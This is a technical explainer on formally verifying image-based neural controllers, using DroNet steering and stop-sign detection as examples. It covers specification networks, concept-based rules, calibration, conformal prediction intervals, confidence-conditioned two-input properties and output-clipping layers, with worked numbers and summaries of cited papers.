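| No | 20 | 760 |

The proof covers the 220 images in the "yes" row. It doesn't need to cover the 760 images correctly marked "no", because the requirement doesn't apply to them. The requirement does apply to the 20 missed bends, but the proof doesn't cover them. Cheng and colleagues call the share of missed bends among all images γ, here 0.02, and say the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, or 98%, provided the network also steers safely on all the images used to train the characterizer.

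The 98% is a share of all images, most of which show no bend. Of the 200 images that do show one, 20 are uncovered, so the relevant figure for a driver approaching a bend is 90%.

The gap widens as the condition gets rarer. If only 1% of images show a bend and the characterizer misses half of them, γ is 0.005 and the guarantee rises to 99.5%, even though half of the bends are uncovered. A characterizer that always outputs "no" would give a guarantee of 99%, and every rule would hold vacuously. It is therefore better to report both γ and the share of bends that the characterizer detects (180/200 in the example).

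The limit must also hold for the 40 false alarms, so they can prevent a proof, though they don't weaken one that succeeds. Some other methods use all four numbers in the table, which is known as a confusion matrix. For example, *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) mentions work on taxiing aircraft that builds a probabilistic model from the matrix.

The engineer has to measure the miss rate on new images, because the method requires a characterizer that makes no errors on its training images. If the characterizer detects the bend in all of 300 independently chosen new images of bends, the engineer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of bends. Three hundred consecutive frames from one video would be much weaker evidence.

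The proof implies that, unless the monitor raises a warning, the characterizer must have missed every bend on which the network steers far left. In the example, this limits such failures to 10% of bends. But the engineer could use the 200 labelled bends to test the steering itself. If the network did not steer far left on any of them, the failure rate would be below about 1.5% with 95% confidence, much lower than the proof's 10% limit. The proof becomes more useful if the characterizer misses very few bends, or if one detector can be tested once and used with many driving networks.

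### A separate specification network

A characterizer that reads a network's own neurons can't be shared between networks in this way. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, train a detector that takes the original image as its input instead. They call it a specification network. Their example is a car that must slow down at a stop sign. If g is a network that detects stop signs and f is the one that controls the car, the requirement is

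for every image x: g(x) = "yes" → f(x) = "decelerate"

They suggest that public collections, regulators or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply tested specification networks, which any manufacturer could then use.

To check such rules, Xie and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou to accept several networks at once and called the result NSV. The solver does not need the specification network to be labeled as such.

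The disadvantage is that the verifier must analyse both networks starting from the pixels, because they share only the input image. If the verifier searched over the late-layer values of each network separately, it could pair a "yes" for one image with the command for another, and the condition would no longer restrict the command.

The experiments used small networks that recognize handwritten digits or German traffic signs. Xie and colleagues repeated each test with five sets of networks, making 2,200 problems in total, and allowed 30 minutes per problem.

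| Rule | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If the specification network detects a class, the classifier outputs that class | Counterexamples, one timeout | Proved in every case |
| If an autoencoder can redraw the image closely and the classifier picks a given class, its confidence is above a threshold | Counterexamples in every case | Counterexamples in every case |
| The outputs of two differently initialised or designed networks stay close together | Counterexamples in every case | Counterexamples in every case |

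The proofs for traffic signs are surprising because they cover every possible image, including static, so two separately trained networks would have to agree wherever the specification network outputs "yes". Xie and colleagues believe the low resolution of the images, 16 by 16 pixels, is the reason. Another possibility is that some specification networks, which had three hidden layers of five neurons each, never output "yes", so the rule held vacuously. The paper does not describe a check for this.

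The autoencoder rule is another way to avoid counterexamples that look like static. It puts a condition on the redrawn image instead of using a generator. Without this condition, Xie and colleagues could not find any counterexamples that resembled a digit, but the two examples they show with it are recognisable.

All of these networks were tiny; the traffic-sign classifier in the proofs had 36 hidden neurons. The results show that existing solvers can handle such rules, but give no evidence that they could do so for a driving network and a realistic stop-sign detector together.

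### When both networks make the same mistake

A verifier compares the two networks with each other and can't check either against the actual scene. Suppose an image contains a stop sign half hidden by a branch. The verifier can find a counterexample if the specification network detects the sign and the car's network doesn't brake, but not if both networks miss the sign.

How much this matters depends on whether the driving network and the detector make mistakes in the same scenes. Suppose the network steers wrongly on 1% of bends and the detector misses 10% of bends. If the mistakes are unrelated, the detector catches about 90% of the wrongly steered bends. Those bends are counterexamples to the rule, so the verifier can't prove it. If glare causes all of the steering mistakes and also makes the detector miss those bends, the verifier may prove the rule even though the car still steers wrongly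 on 1% of bends.

For this reason Xie and colleagues advise training the specification network on different data, and preferably with a different architecture and training settings. This reduces the risk but can't remove it, because some images are hard for any network. If both data sets were recorded only in good weather, the two networks would also share that gap.

A characterizer that takes late-layer neuron values as input is more likely to share the driving network's mistakes, because it can only use what that network has extracted from the image. If the early layers discard the information about the bend, both the steering output and the characterizer are likely to be wrong.

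### Conditions written in words

A characterizer and a specification network both need labelled images for each new condition. Vision-language models, which are trained on images and their captions, offer a way to avoid this labelling. One such model, CLIP, turns each image or sentence into a list of numbers, and the lists are similar when an image and a sentence match.

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, used CLIP to check an image classifier with ten classes, such as truck, plane and frog. Their rules compare two concepts. For example, if the classifier outputs "truck", the image should match captions about wheels better than captions about ears. Rules written in the same language can also have concepts in the condition, as in "if the image has ears, the output is not 'truck'".

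Including CLIP's image network in the proof would be far too expensive. Mangal and colleagues instead fitted a linear map from the classifier's late-layer values w to CLIP's values, z = Mw + d. It accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's values on test images. CLIP measures a match by the cosine of the angle between two lists, so "wheels more than ears" means

(z · q₁) / (|z| |q₁|) > (z · q₂) / (|z| |q₂|)

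where q₁ and q₂ are CLIP's lists for the two concepts. The length |z| is the same on both sides and cancels, which leaves a linear inequality in w. The classifier had only one layer after w, also linear, so a solver needed just a few seconds per rule.

As in the Audi study, the verifier searched only the ranges that the late-layer values had reached on real images. Most proofs still failed. Mangal and colleagues found that the rules held only in small regions and that noise in the ranges often explained the violations. Splitting the images of a class into groups with similar neuron patterns gave smaller boxes and milder violations. Every rule held in three of these boxes, but each contained only a single point.

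One example from the study shows how a classifier's mistake can carry over to a condition. The classifier labelled a photograph of a plane as a ship. CLIP identified the plane when given the photograph itself, but the result was "ship" when it was given the classifier's late-layer values through the linear map.

Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, used the same kind of map to estimate how often this happens. They attributed about 40% of ordinary misclassifications to the layers that extract features from the image and about 60% to the final layer. For images altered by an adversarial attack, they attributed about 90% to the earlier layers. In a network like this one, a condition based on late-layer values might therefore expose many ordinary mistakes, but for most mistakes caused by an attacker, those values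 would already be wrong. The estimate depends on CLIP being right about the images, and it may not apply to a steering network, whose late layers keep less information about the scene than a classifier's.

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) uses a generative model to express the driving property "on images of left turns, steer left". It groups the model's latent vectors by the control action recorded with each image, rather than by a label for the road, so the condition becomes a region of latent vectors.

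### Searching for images that break a concept rule

Falsifiers can use concept conditions too. The extended version of *Attack logics, not outputs*, from October 2026, adds a simple linear detector for each concept to a trained classifier. The detectors can be attached to different layers, which helps because colours and shapes may be easier to detect early in the network than near the output. The paper also criticises the use of CLIP for concepts that are close in meaning and differ only slightly in appearance, such as "circle" and "octagon". CLIP could well have the same difficulty with "gentle bend" and "strong bend".

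A typical rule is "if the sign is red and octagonal, the output is 'stop sign'". The attack uses PGD to change an image until the detectors report red and octagonal but the classifier does not output "stop sign". Someone then has to look at the image to find out whether the fault is in the classifier or in a detector, which may, for example, still report red after the change has turned the sign grey.

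The researchers then retrained classifiers on the images they had found. In one test, they had pasted a small coloured rectangle into the traffic-sign images of each class, so that the networks could learn the rectangle instead of the sign. One transformer network started with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.13. Retraining on images that broke the rules raised it to 0.94, compared with 0.93 for ordinary PGD images. Images altered to obey the rules better, used as a control, also gave 0.93, so nearly all of the improvement came from retraining on altered images of any kind. Against new PGD attacks, the network retrained on rule-breaking images scored 0.68, compared with 0.89 for the one retrained on PGD images.

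The paper also warns against judging a network by the share of rules it satisfies. If a detector never outputs "octagonal", the classifier satisfies the stop-sign rule on every image, even if it relies entirely on the coloured rectangle. Running the detector on real pictures of stop signs would reveal that it fails to recognise octagons.

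## What changes when the condition is the network's own confidence?

DroNet's collision probability is an estimate of how likely a collision is, whereas a network's confidence is an estimate of how likely its own answer is to be correct. For a classifier, confidence usually means the highest class probability. A collision probability of 0.05 therefore means 95% confidence that the way is clear, 0.95 means 95% confidence in a collision, and confidence is lowest at 0.5.

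A condition on danger selects the scenes in which some behaviour is appropriate, such as flying straight when nothing is in the way. If the condition is the network's confidence, it instead selects the answers that the engineer intends to use, and a person or a simpler controller handles the rest. The limits in DroNet's ten bands widen steadily as p rises from 0 to 1, so they follow predicted danger, whereas a rule based on confidence would treat p = 0.05 and p = 0.95 alike.

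### A drone can obey the rule and still crash

Predicted danger can differ from actual danger, which gives four cases. The speeds below are those DroNet's controller settles at if the predicted collision probability stays constant.

| Network's output | Nothing ahead | Obstacle ahead |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.05 | At most 5° of steering at 95% of top speed, which is right unless the road bends | At most 5° of steering at 95% of top speed, so the drone probably crashes |
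| p = 0.95 | Up to 90° of steering at 5% of top speed, which wastes time | Up to 90° of steering at 5% of top speed, so the drone can turn away but doesn't have to |

If the network misses an obstacle and predicts a collision probability of 0.05, the lowest band requires almost straight flight. A verifier cannot detect the mistake, because neither the condition nor the limit refers to the obstacle. A network that returned p = 0.05 and an angle of zero for every image would satisfy all ten properties but fly straight into any wall in its path.

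The rule can even forbid the safer action. Suppose that for an image of a wall the network outputs p = 0.05 and an angle of 20 degrees, enough to miss the wall. This output is a counterexample to the property. Retraining the network to remove it might satisfy the property either by raising p to 0.25, which is an improvement, or by reducing the angle to 5 degrees, which would cause a crash.

### Calibration puts a number on the missed obstacles

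A network is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. If DroNet is calibrated and outputs about 0.05 for each of 6,000 recorded images, about 300 of them show a real collision risk. Those 300 images belong in the table cell where the drone crashes. Calibration lets us estimate how many images fall in that cell, but it doesn't reduce the number.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. An engineer sorts the images into bins by predicted probability, compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. The result can be small even when the predictions are badly wrong for some conditions. For example, a bin of 6,000 images with an average prediction of 5% looks perfectly calibrated if 300 of them contain an obstacle. But if 5,000 of the images were taken in daylight and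 all 300 obstacle images are among the 1,000 taken at dusk, the true risk at dusk is 30%.

Calibration doesn't require a network to tell scenes apart. If 5% of all images show an obstacle, a network that outputs 0.05 for every image is perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying which images show one.

A conditional output property covers every image in the box, so an average over data can't support it. Calibration can't be assessed on a single image, because the obstacle is either there or not. The box also contains images unlike any in the data, so there are no observed frequencies to compare with their predicted probabilities.

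Small changes to the images can disturb calibration too. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that raise or lower a classifier's confidence without changing its answer. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) defines a certified calibration error, the largest expected calibration error that could result from altering every image in a data set by up to a given amount. The paper estimates this maximum numerically, so its certificate is approximate. *CalCErt* (October 2026) computes upper limits on the miscalibration in each bin for medical image classifiers. It combines the measured gaps with a statistical margin and a bound on how far the confidence can move near each image. That bound relies on estimates of how quickly the confidence changes. The last two papers still concern averages over a set of images.

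A verifier can prove a statement about an average if someone supplies the input distribution as a formula. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's outputs meet a requirement. They divide the input space, as Boetius, Leue and Sutter do, and choose the pieces using samples near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. A formula for the input distribution is realistic for sensor noise, but nobody has one for street scenes.

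### Predicted variance

DroNet's steering output is a single number with no confidence attached. One remedy is to add an output for the variance v of the error, and to train both outputs with the loss

(y − s)² / (2v) + ½ ln v

where y is the correct angle and s the predicted one. For a given error, this loss is smallest when v equals the squared error. If the angle is typically wrong by 3 degrees in some kind of scene, training pushes the predicted standard deviation σ, the square root of v, towards 3 degrees there.

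An engineer might require gentle steering whenever the network is unsure:

for every x in B: σ(x) > 5° → −10° ≤ s(x) ≤ 10°

Many networks output ln v instead of v, and the condition then becomes ln v > 3.22, a threshold on an output. A proof would relate σ to s for every image in the box, but it would not show that σ is large when the angle is badly wrong, because the network learned σ only from images with known angles.

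### Quantiles

Another remedy is to predict a range. *Relaxed Quantile Regression* (2024) describes the standard approach as a network with two outputs, each trained to estimate a quantile of the correct value. For steering, these could be the angle q₅ that the correct angle falls below 5% of the time and the angle q₉₅ that it falls below 95% of the time. The training loss, called the pinball loss, weights errors differently in the two directions. For q₉₅, each degree too low adds 0.95 to the loss, and each degree too high adds 0.05. Minimizing the loss therefore moves the output to where only about one correct angle in twenty lies above it.

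Kivaranovic, Johnson and Leeb (2019), in *Adaptive, Distribution-Free Prediction Intervals for Deep Networks*, use three outputs, so that the network gives a single best estimate as well as a range. This allows a check that the outputs agree with each other:

for every x in B: q₉₅(x) − q₅(x) ≤ 10° → q₅(x) ≤ s(x) ≤ q₉₅(x)

An image for which the network predicts a range of 2 to 8 degrees and a steering angle of −15 degrees is a counterexample. Any image for which q₉₅ is below q₅ is also a counterexample, because the width is then negative and no angle can satisfy the limit. Every part of the property is linear in the outputs, so existing tools can check it as written. If the property holds, the angle never contradicts a narrow range, but the range may still be wrong.

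### Conformal intervals

Trained quantiles can be systematically too narrow. Conformal prediction corrects them with data that the network has not seen in training. *Generative Quantile Bayesian Prediction* (2025) describes the combination as two stages, in which quantile regression supplies an interval that adapts to each input and the conformal step then adjusts its coverage. Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, give the procedure, which for 90% coverage works as follows:

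1. Set aside some images with known correct angles, say 99.
2. For each one, compute the score max(q₅ − y, y − q₉₅). This is the distance by which the correct angle y lies outside the range, and it is negative if y lies inside.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, Q.
4. For a new image, use the interval from q₅ − Q to q₉₅ + Q.

If Q is 1.5 degrees, every interval grows by 1.5 degrees at each end. The correct angle for a new image then lies in its interval with a probability of at least 90%. This holds only if the new image and the 99 are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are independent draws from the same source. Images from a different city or season would break this assumption. *Conformal Prediction of Motion Control Performance for an Automated Vehicle* (2024) applies the method to a vehicle with failing actuators, under the similar condition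 that test data follow the same distribution as the calibration data.

Because Q is a constant once the engineer has computed it, the interval can appear in a property:

for every x in B: p(x) ≤ 0.1 → −10° ≤ q₅(x) − Q and q₉₅(x) + Q ≤ 10°

This requires the whole interval, instead of one predicted angle, to stay within 10 degrees when the predicted risk is low. A verifier could prove this property for every image. The conformal guarantee would add that the interval contains the correct angle for at least 90% of all images on average. If only 15% of images have p ≤ 0.1, the intervals could still miss the correct angle for two-thirds of those images. The engineer can avoid this by choosing Q from images that satisfy the condition, which gives 90% coverage within that group but doesn't identify the images whose intervals miss the correct angle.

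Jeary and colleagues use verifiers to strengthen the conformal guarantee so that it still holds when someone makes small malicious changes to the new image. In one version, a verifier bounds q₅ and q₉₅ in a small box around each calibration image, and the engineer uses the largest score those bounds allow. Suppose the correct angle is 5 degrees and the range is −2 to 4, so the score is 1. If the verifier shows that q₉₅ stays above 3.2 and q₅ below −1.5 throughout the box, the score becomes 1.8. Larger scores give a larger Q and wider intervals. In the other version, the verifier runs on each new image instead of the calibration images. Loose bounds make the intervals wider than necessary but leave the guarantee valid. In tests on image classifiers and simulated control tasks, coverage was always above the required level.

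*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) also describes how to keep the ordinary intervals unchanged and certify a range that their coverage will stay in, with high probability, if someone alters the inputs. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025), existing methods either enlarge the prediction sets or fail against some kinds and sizes of attack.

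### Comparing two inputs when one answer is confident

Confidence has been most useful to verifiers in a different kind of property, which compares the network's outputs for two inputs. For a classifier, the desired property is that similar inputs always receive the same class, but no classifier that uses more than one class can satisfy this over a whole input box. Inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together.

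Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, therefore apply the requirement only where the network is confident:

for every x and x′ in B: (|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every coordinate i) and conf(x) > κ → class(x) = class(x′)

Here κ is the confidence threshold and εᵢ is the largest permitted difference in coordinate i. A boundary is acceptable as long as the network has low confidence near it. A counterexample is now a pair of inputs, so verification uses self-composition, which runs two copies of the network side by side. One copy receives x, the other receives x′, and linear inequalities keep the two inputs close. An ordinary verifier can treat the two copies as a single network with twice as many inputs.

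The difficulty is the softmax, the function that turns a classifier's final scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities. Marabou, the verifier they used, handles only functions made of straight-line pieces. The probability of class i equals a sigmoid applied to

zᵢ − ln(sum of e^(zⱼ) over the other classes)

The logarithm lies between the largest of the other scores, m, and m + ln(n − 1). The probability is therefore at most sigmoid(zᵢ − m) and at least sigmoid(zᵢ − m − ln(n − 1)). Athavale and colleagues use the lower value, and replace the sigmoid with 35 straight segments that are never wrong by more than δ = 0.005. (Two formulas in their paper have a plus sign before the last logarithm, but their proof needs a minus.) The approximate confidence can fall short of the true one by at most

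b = (n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ

To certify the real network at confidence κ, they check the approximate one at κ − b. Every input above κ is then included. Their soundness theorem also requires the approximate confidence to exceed 0.5, so that both versions choose the same class. Together these two conditions set a minimum for κ, which rises quickly with the number of classes:

| Classes | Error b, without the 2δ | Lowest κ covered in full |
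|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.50 | None |

Athavale and colleagues themselves describe the method as limited to between two and five outputs.

They tested it on four networks of up to 50 neurons used for decisions about people. For one that rates credit risk, they found counterexamples at confidence levels below 0.7 and proofs above 0.75. A binary search for the lowest safe threshold took 45 seconds. They also checked fairness, which requires that two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute receive the same class. For a three-class network that predicts reoffending, the verifier reported a counterexample involving ethnicity at a threshold of 0.99 and proved the network fair at 0.999, after almost three hours. When they ran the real network on the counterexample, its confidence was only 0.969. The network is unfair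 for thresholds below 0.969 and fair above 0.999, but the approximation leaves the levels in between undecided.

### A tighter method and a weaker requirement

A newer tool, TwoSafe, avoids approximating the sigmoid. If the confidence in class i exceeds κ, then its score zᵢ must exceed every other score by more than ln(κ / (1 − κ)), which is about 2.2 for κ = 0.9. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) use these linear inequalities as the condition in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*. Some inputs satisfy the inequalities even though their confidence is below κ. For example, the scores 2.2, 0 and 0 satisfy them for κ = 0.9, but the confidence is only 0.82. Such inputs can cause false alarms but not false proofs, and the tool runs the network on a suspected counterexample before reporting it.

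TwoSafe also tracks the difference between the two copies from layer to layer. For an input that ranges from 0 to 1, with a permitted difference of 0.1, it writes

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c

where a, b and c each lie between −1 and 1. The shared term a moves both inputs together, so the verifier never loses track of how close they are.

The 2026 paper also proposes a weaker, symmetric property that applies only if the network is confident about both inputs. This suits systems in which a person reviews every low-confidence answer, because if the answer changed from a confident "dog" to a hesitant "cat", a person would review the "cat" answer.

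The largest test network recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings and has 500 ReLUs. With every reading between −1 and 1 and a permitted difference of 0.01, TwoSafe proved the original property at a confidence of 0.99 in 2.5 seconds, while the 2024 tool ran out of memory. At 0.9, TwoSafe could not decide the original property in two hours but proved the symmetric property in 11 seconds. At 0.6, it found a counterexample to the symmetric property.

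Raising the confidence threshold generally makes a proof easier because fewer inputs meet it. For an ACAS Xu network, checking the original property took 6,742 seconds at a threshold of 0.7 and 182 seconds at 0.99. But the proof is vacuous if no input reaches the threshold. TwoSafe tests the centres of the regions it analyses to find an input that does. It found one for every benchmark except ACAS Xu, so the ACAS Xu proofs may be vacuous.

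### From "same class" to "nearly the same angle"

For a steering network, "same class" becomes "angles that differ by at most δ", where δ is now a tolerance in degrees:

for every x and x′ in B: (|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i) and q₉₅(x) − q₅(x) ≤ 10° → |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ δ

Self-composition can be used unchanged. The width of the range is already linear in the outputs, so the softmax approximation is no longer necessary and its limit on the number of classes no longer applies. The search needs only two cases, one in which s(x) is too large and one in which s(x′) is too large.

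*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) shows how to pass the version without a confidence condition to existing verifiers. One small auxiliary network generates the pair of inputs by adding a bounded change to x and clipping the result to the box. Another subtracts the difference between the outputs from the tolerance, and the result must never be negative. Both networks are constructed by hand instead of trained, so they represent the requirement exactly.

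Confidence matters less here than it does for classifiers, because a continuous output has no jump at a boundary and the property can hold without any condition. However, a strict tolerance then limits the whole range of steering angles. If ε is 0.01, a hundred steps lead from any image in the box to any other, so a tolerance of half a degree per step would restrict all steering angles to a span of 50 degrees. With the condition, the angle may change faster where the network is unsure. This makes sense at a fork in the road, because the network has to switch somewhere between the images where it should steer left and those where it should steer right.

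DroNet's collision output can be used directly because it is a two-class classifier. A confidence above 0.9 means that the collision probability p is either below 0.1 or above 0.9. The two-input property then rules out, among other things, a small change to an image that moves p from above 0.9 to below 0.5.

### Splitting on the difference between two copies

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, a verifier that checks whether the outputs of two copies of a network differ by at most δ, without a confidence condition. Each neuron has two inputs, u in one copy and u′ in the other. SABRE splits on whether u − u′ is positive, whereas ordinary branch and bound would split on whether u is positive. If u − u′ is positive, ReLU(u) − ReLU(u′) must lie between 0 and u − u′, and if it is negative, between u − u′ and 0.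 These bounds still leave some error, so SABRE cannot settle every problem however long it runs.

Fukuda and colleagues tested it on 817 problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. RaVeN, an earlier tool without splitting, solved 115 of them. The table shows how many more each kind of splitting solved. For ordinary splitting, it gives the result of the better of two versions.

| Benchmark | Problems | RaVeN | Added by ordinary splitting | Added by SABRE |
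|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 12 | 67 |
| Digits, fully connected network | 156 | 31 | 27 | 54 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 156 | 23 | 8 | 27 |
| Small colour pictures | 158 | 10 | 31 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 24 | 33 |

SABRE and RaVeN together solved 319 problems, or 39%. On the colour pictures, SABRE did worse than ordinary splitting, mainly when the two inputs had to be very close, but did better once the permitted difference reached 3/256.

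The image problems are also far from global, because both inputs must lie within 12/256 or less of one known picture. For DroNet's whole box, verification would involve 80,000 pixels, each free to take any value from 0 to 1 as long as the two images stayed close. Adding a condition on confidence looks straightforward, because SABRE solves a linear program for each subproblem and a limit on the width of a predicted range would be one more inequality. Fukuda and colleagues did not test this.

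### A network that is never confident

If the requirement applies only above a confidence threshold, a network can satisfy it by keeping its confidence below the threshold everywhere, and it can do so without changing its decisions. Suppose a two-class network's scores never differ by more than 4, so its confidence is at most 0.98. Dividing all its scores by 4 leaves every decision the same but lowers the maximum confidence to 0.73. The network then satisfies any two-input property with a threshold of 0.75. A steering network can do the same by widening its predicted range.

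In the 2024 paper, Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that low-confidence networks can be vacuously safe. They reply that an accurate network with low confidence is miscalibrated, and that other research deals with calibration. This answers the case of the divided scores, but not that of a network that outputs 0.5 for each of two equally common classes on every input. That network is right half the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence never exceeds the threshold. Conformal prediction doesn't prevent vacuous safety either. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) notes that the conformal guarantee holds whatever the model's accuracy, and that a poor model just gets larger prediction sets.

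A network can also avoid the steering limit through high confidence, if low confidence is what triggers the limit. In the example with predicted variance, it can do this by always outputting a small σ.

To prevent an escape through low confidence, the engineer has to require confidence somewhere. Requiring it over the whole box would be wrong, because a network should be unsure about static, and a two-class network has to pass through 0.5 between an image of one class and an image of the other. The requirement belongs in small boxes around recorded images. For a recorded image k with correct angle yₖ and a small box Bₖ around it, it could be

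for every x in Bₖ: q₉₅(x) − q₅(x) ≤ 10° and q₅(x) ≤ yₖ ≤ q₉₅(x)

This test has no condition, so a network can't pass it vacuously. The second part is necessary because, without it, a network that always returned the same narrow range and the same angle would pass this test and satisfy the two-input property. Some recorded scenes are ambiguous, so the engineer should expect some failures and report the share of images that pass.

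The same approach helps with missed obstacles. For each recorded image with an obstacle within 2 metres, the engineer can require a collision probability of at least 0.9 throughout a small box around the image, and for each image of a clear path, a probability of at most 0.1. A network that outputs the same probability for every image, such as 0.05 or 0.95, cannot meet both requirements.

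## Can the limit be built in instead of checked?

The condition and the limit of a band property both concern numbers that the network outputs, so a few lines of code can correct the steering angle before the controller uses it. If d(p) is the largest angle permitted at collision probability p, the code replaces the steering angle s with

s′ = max(−d(p), min(d(p), s))

Programmers call this clipping. It leaves a permitted angle unchanged and moves any other angle to the nearest permitted value. For p = 0.15 and s = 12°, the limit is 10°. The inner part gives min(10, 12) = 10 and the outer part gives max(−10, 10) = 10, so the angle becomes 10°.

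The proof that the result always obeys the limit takes two lines:

- s′ ≥ −d(p), because a maximum is at least as large as each of its arguments.
- s′ ≤ d(p), because −d(p) and min(d(p), s) are both at most d(p).

The proof assumes only that d(p) is not negative and that the network returns ordinary numbers. It doesn't depend on the image or the weights, so it holds for any image and stays valid after retraining. Clipping the angle leaves p unchanged, so it can't move an image into another band. Rounding can't push the angle past the limit either, because max and min return one of their arguments exactly.

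An engineer can still enter the limit in the wrong units, just as they can in a property file. Running the clipping code without the network on a grid of values for p and s would reveal the mistake.

The guarantee covers only the angle that enters DroNet's controller. The controller averages this angle with its previous command, so the new command can still exceed the limit. Clipping after the averaging would keep the command within the limit, but the command could then drop from 80 to 5 degrees in a single frame.

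### Where clipping does harm

Clipping enforces the rule even when the rule forbids the right action. If the network predicts a low collision probability in front of a wall but outputs an angle that would steer the drone past it, clipping reduces the angle to 5 degrees. Clipping also reduces the angle of a correct sharp turn on an empty road.

If the correct angle lies within the limit, clipping never increases the steering error. With a correct angle of 8 degrees, a limit of 10 and an output of 12, clipping reduces the error from 4 degrees to 2. But if the correct angle is 30 degrees and the limit is 5, the error is at least 25 degrees whatever the network outputs. The loss of accuracy therefore depends largely on how often the correct angle exceeds the limit.

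The staircase of limits can also make the steering jump. Suppose the network steadily outputs 25 degrees while p rises from 0.199 to 0.201. The clipped angle then jumps from 10 to 20 degrees. If camera noise moves p back and forth across 0.2, the steering jumps back and forth with it. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) lists steering that changes too fast among the ways a car can violate driving requirements, such as those for ride comfort.

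### A limit without jumps

A continuous limit removes the jump at the band edges. To keep all ten band properties true, it must never rise above the staircase. One function that meets both requirements is

d(p) = max(5, 50p, 100p − 10)

This limit is 5 degrees up to p = 0.1, rises linearly to 10 degrees at p = 0.2, and then rises by 1 degree for each 0.01 until it reaches 90 degrees at p = 1. Between p = 0.199 and p = 0.201, it rises only from 9.95 to 10.1 degrees. But it is stricter than the staircase inside most bands. At p = 0.15, it reduces an angle of 12 degrees to 7.5 degrees, while the staircase reduces it to 10.

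From one image to the next, the clipped angle changes by at most the change in the network's own angle or the change in the limit, whichever is larger. If p moves by 0.01 and the network's angle by half a degree, the clipped angle moves by at most 1 degree. But if p jumps from 0.1 to 0.8 between frames, the limit rises from 5 to 70 degrees, and a continuous formula can't prevent that.

Clipping also works for limits that are awkward for a verifier to handle, such as a cap on speed multiplied by steering angle. Once the network has computed p, the cap is simply a limit on the angle.

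### Slowing down instead of steering less

Clipping keeps the probability and corrects the angle, but a layer can also keep the angle and correct the probability. Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, describe the Disjunctive Refinement Layer (DRL), an output layer for rules that combine linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". The user orders the outputs, and the layer moves each one, if necessary, to the nearest value that the earlier ones permit. If the probability comes first, the layer clips the steering angle. If the angle comes first, the pair (0.15, 12°) keeps its angle, and the layer raises the probability to just above 0.2, where 12 degrees is allowed.

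For DroNet, the reversed order would slow the drone down. A 30-degree turn at p = 0.05 would raise the probability to just above 0.3, so the speed would settle at about 70% of the maximum instead of 95%. The drone could then follow a sharp bend on an empty road, which fits the apparent purpose of the rule better than forcing it to fly nearly straight. The correction could never speed the drone up, because the limits widen as p rises. However, the raised probability would no longer estimate collision risk, so other software that needs this estimate should use the original.

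No collision probability permits a 100-degree turn, so a layer that sets the steering angle before the probability must keep the angle within 90 degrees. DRL derives such unstated limits before training by eliminating the outputs one at a time, from last to first. With many outputs and rules, this can produce a very large number of limits.

Stoian and Giunchiglia tested DRL on networks that generate rows of tabular data. Without the layer, more than half of the rows broke the rules in 13 of 25 combinations of network and data set, and in five of those, every row did. With the layer, no rows broke the rules. The generated data also became more useful for training other models, though a steering network might not benefit in the same way.

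*DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) corrects all the outputs together by finding the permitted values with the smallest total change. For the pair (0.15, 12°), the layer can lower the angle by 2 degrees or raise the probability by 0.05. With angles in degrees, 0.05 is less than 2, so the layer raises the probability. In radians, the 2 degrees become 0.035, which is less than 0.05, so the layer lowers the angle. The choice of units would therefore determine whether the drone slows down or turns less sharply.

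The exact version of their layer also has to go through every combination of ways to satisfy the active rules. A band property holds if p is below the band, p is above it, or the angle is within the limit. Ten such properties give up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. An engineer can avoid this by writing the staircase as one rule with ten permitted rectangles.

Not every layer of this kind gives an exact guarantee. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly adjusts the outputs to satisfy nonlinear rules. Under certain conditions, the outputs satisfy these rules to within any tolerance the user chooses.

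### Training with the limit in place

An engineer can add clipping to a finished network or train the network with the clipping already there. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, developed an output layer for the second approach. For one output with limits of ±d, it computes

s + ReLU(−d − s) − ReLU(s − d)

which equals the clipped angle. They prove that the layer always enforces its limits, and that a network with the layer can still approximate any function that obeys them.

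In one experiment, controllers were trained to steer a simulated vehicle around two obstacles while keeping a combined penalty on the vehicle's state and the control effort low. The safety limits required more than avoiding collisions.

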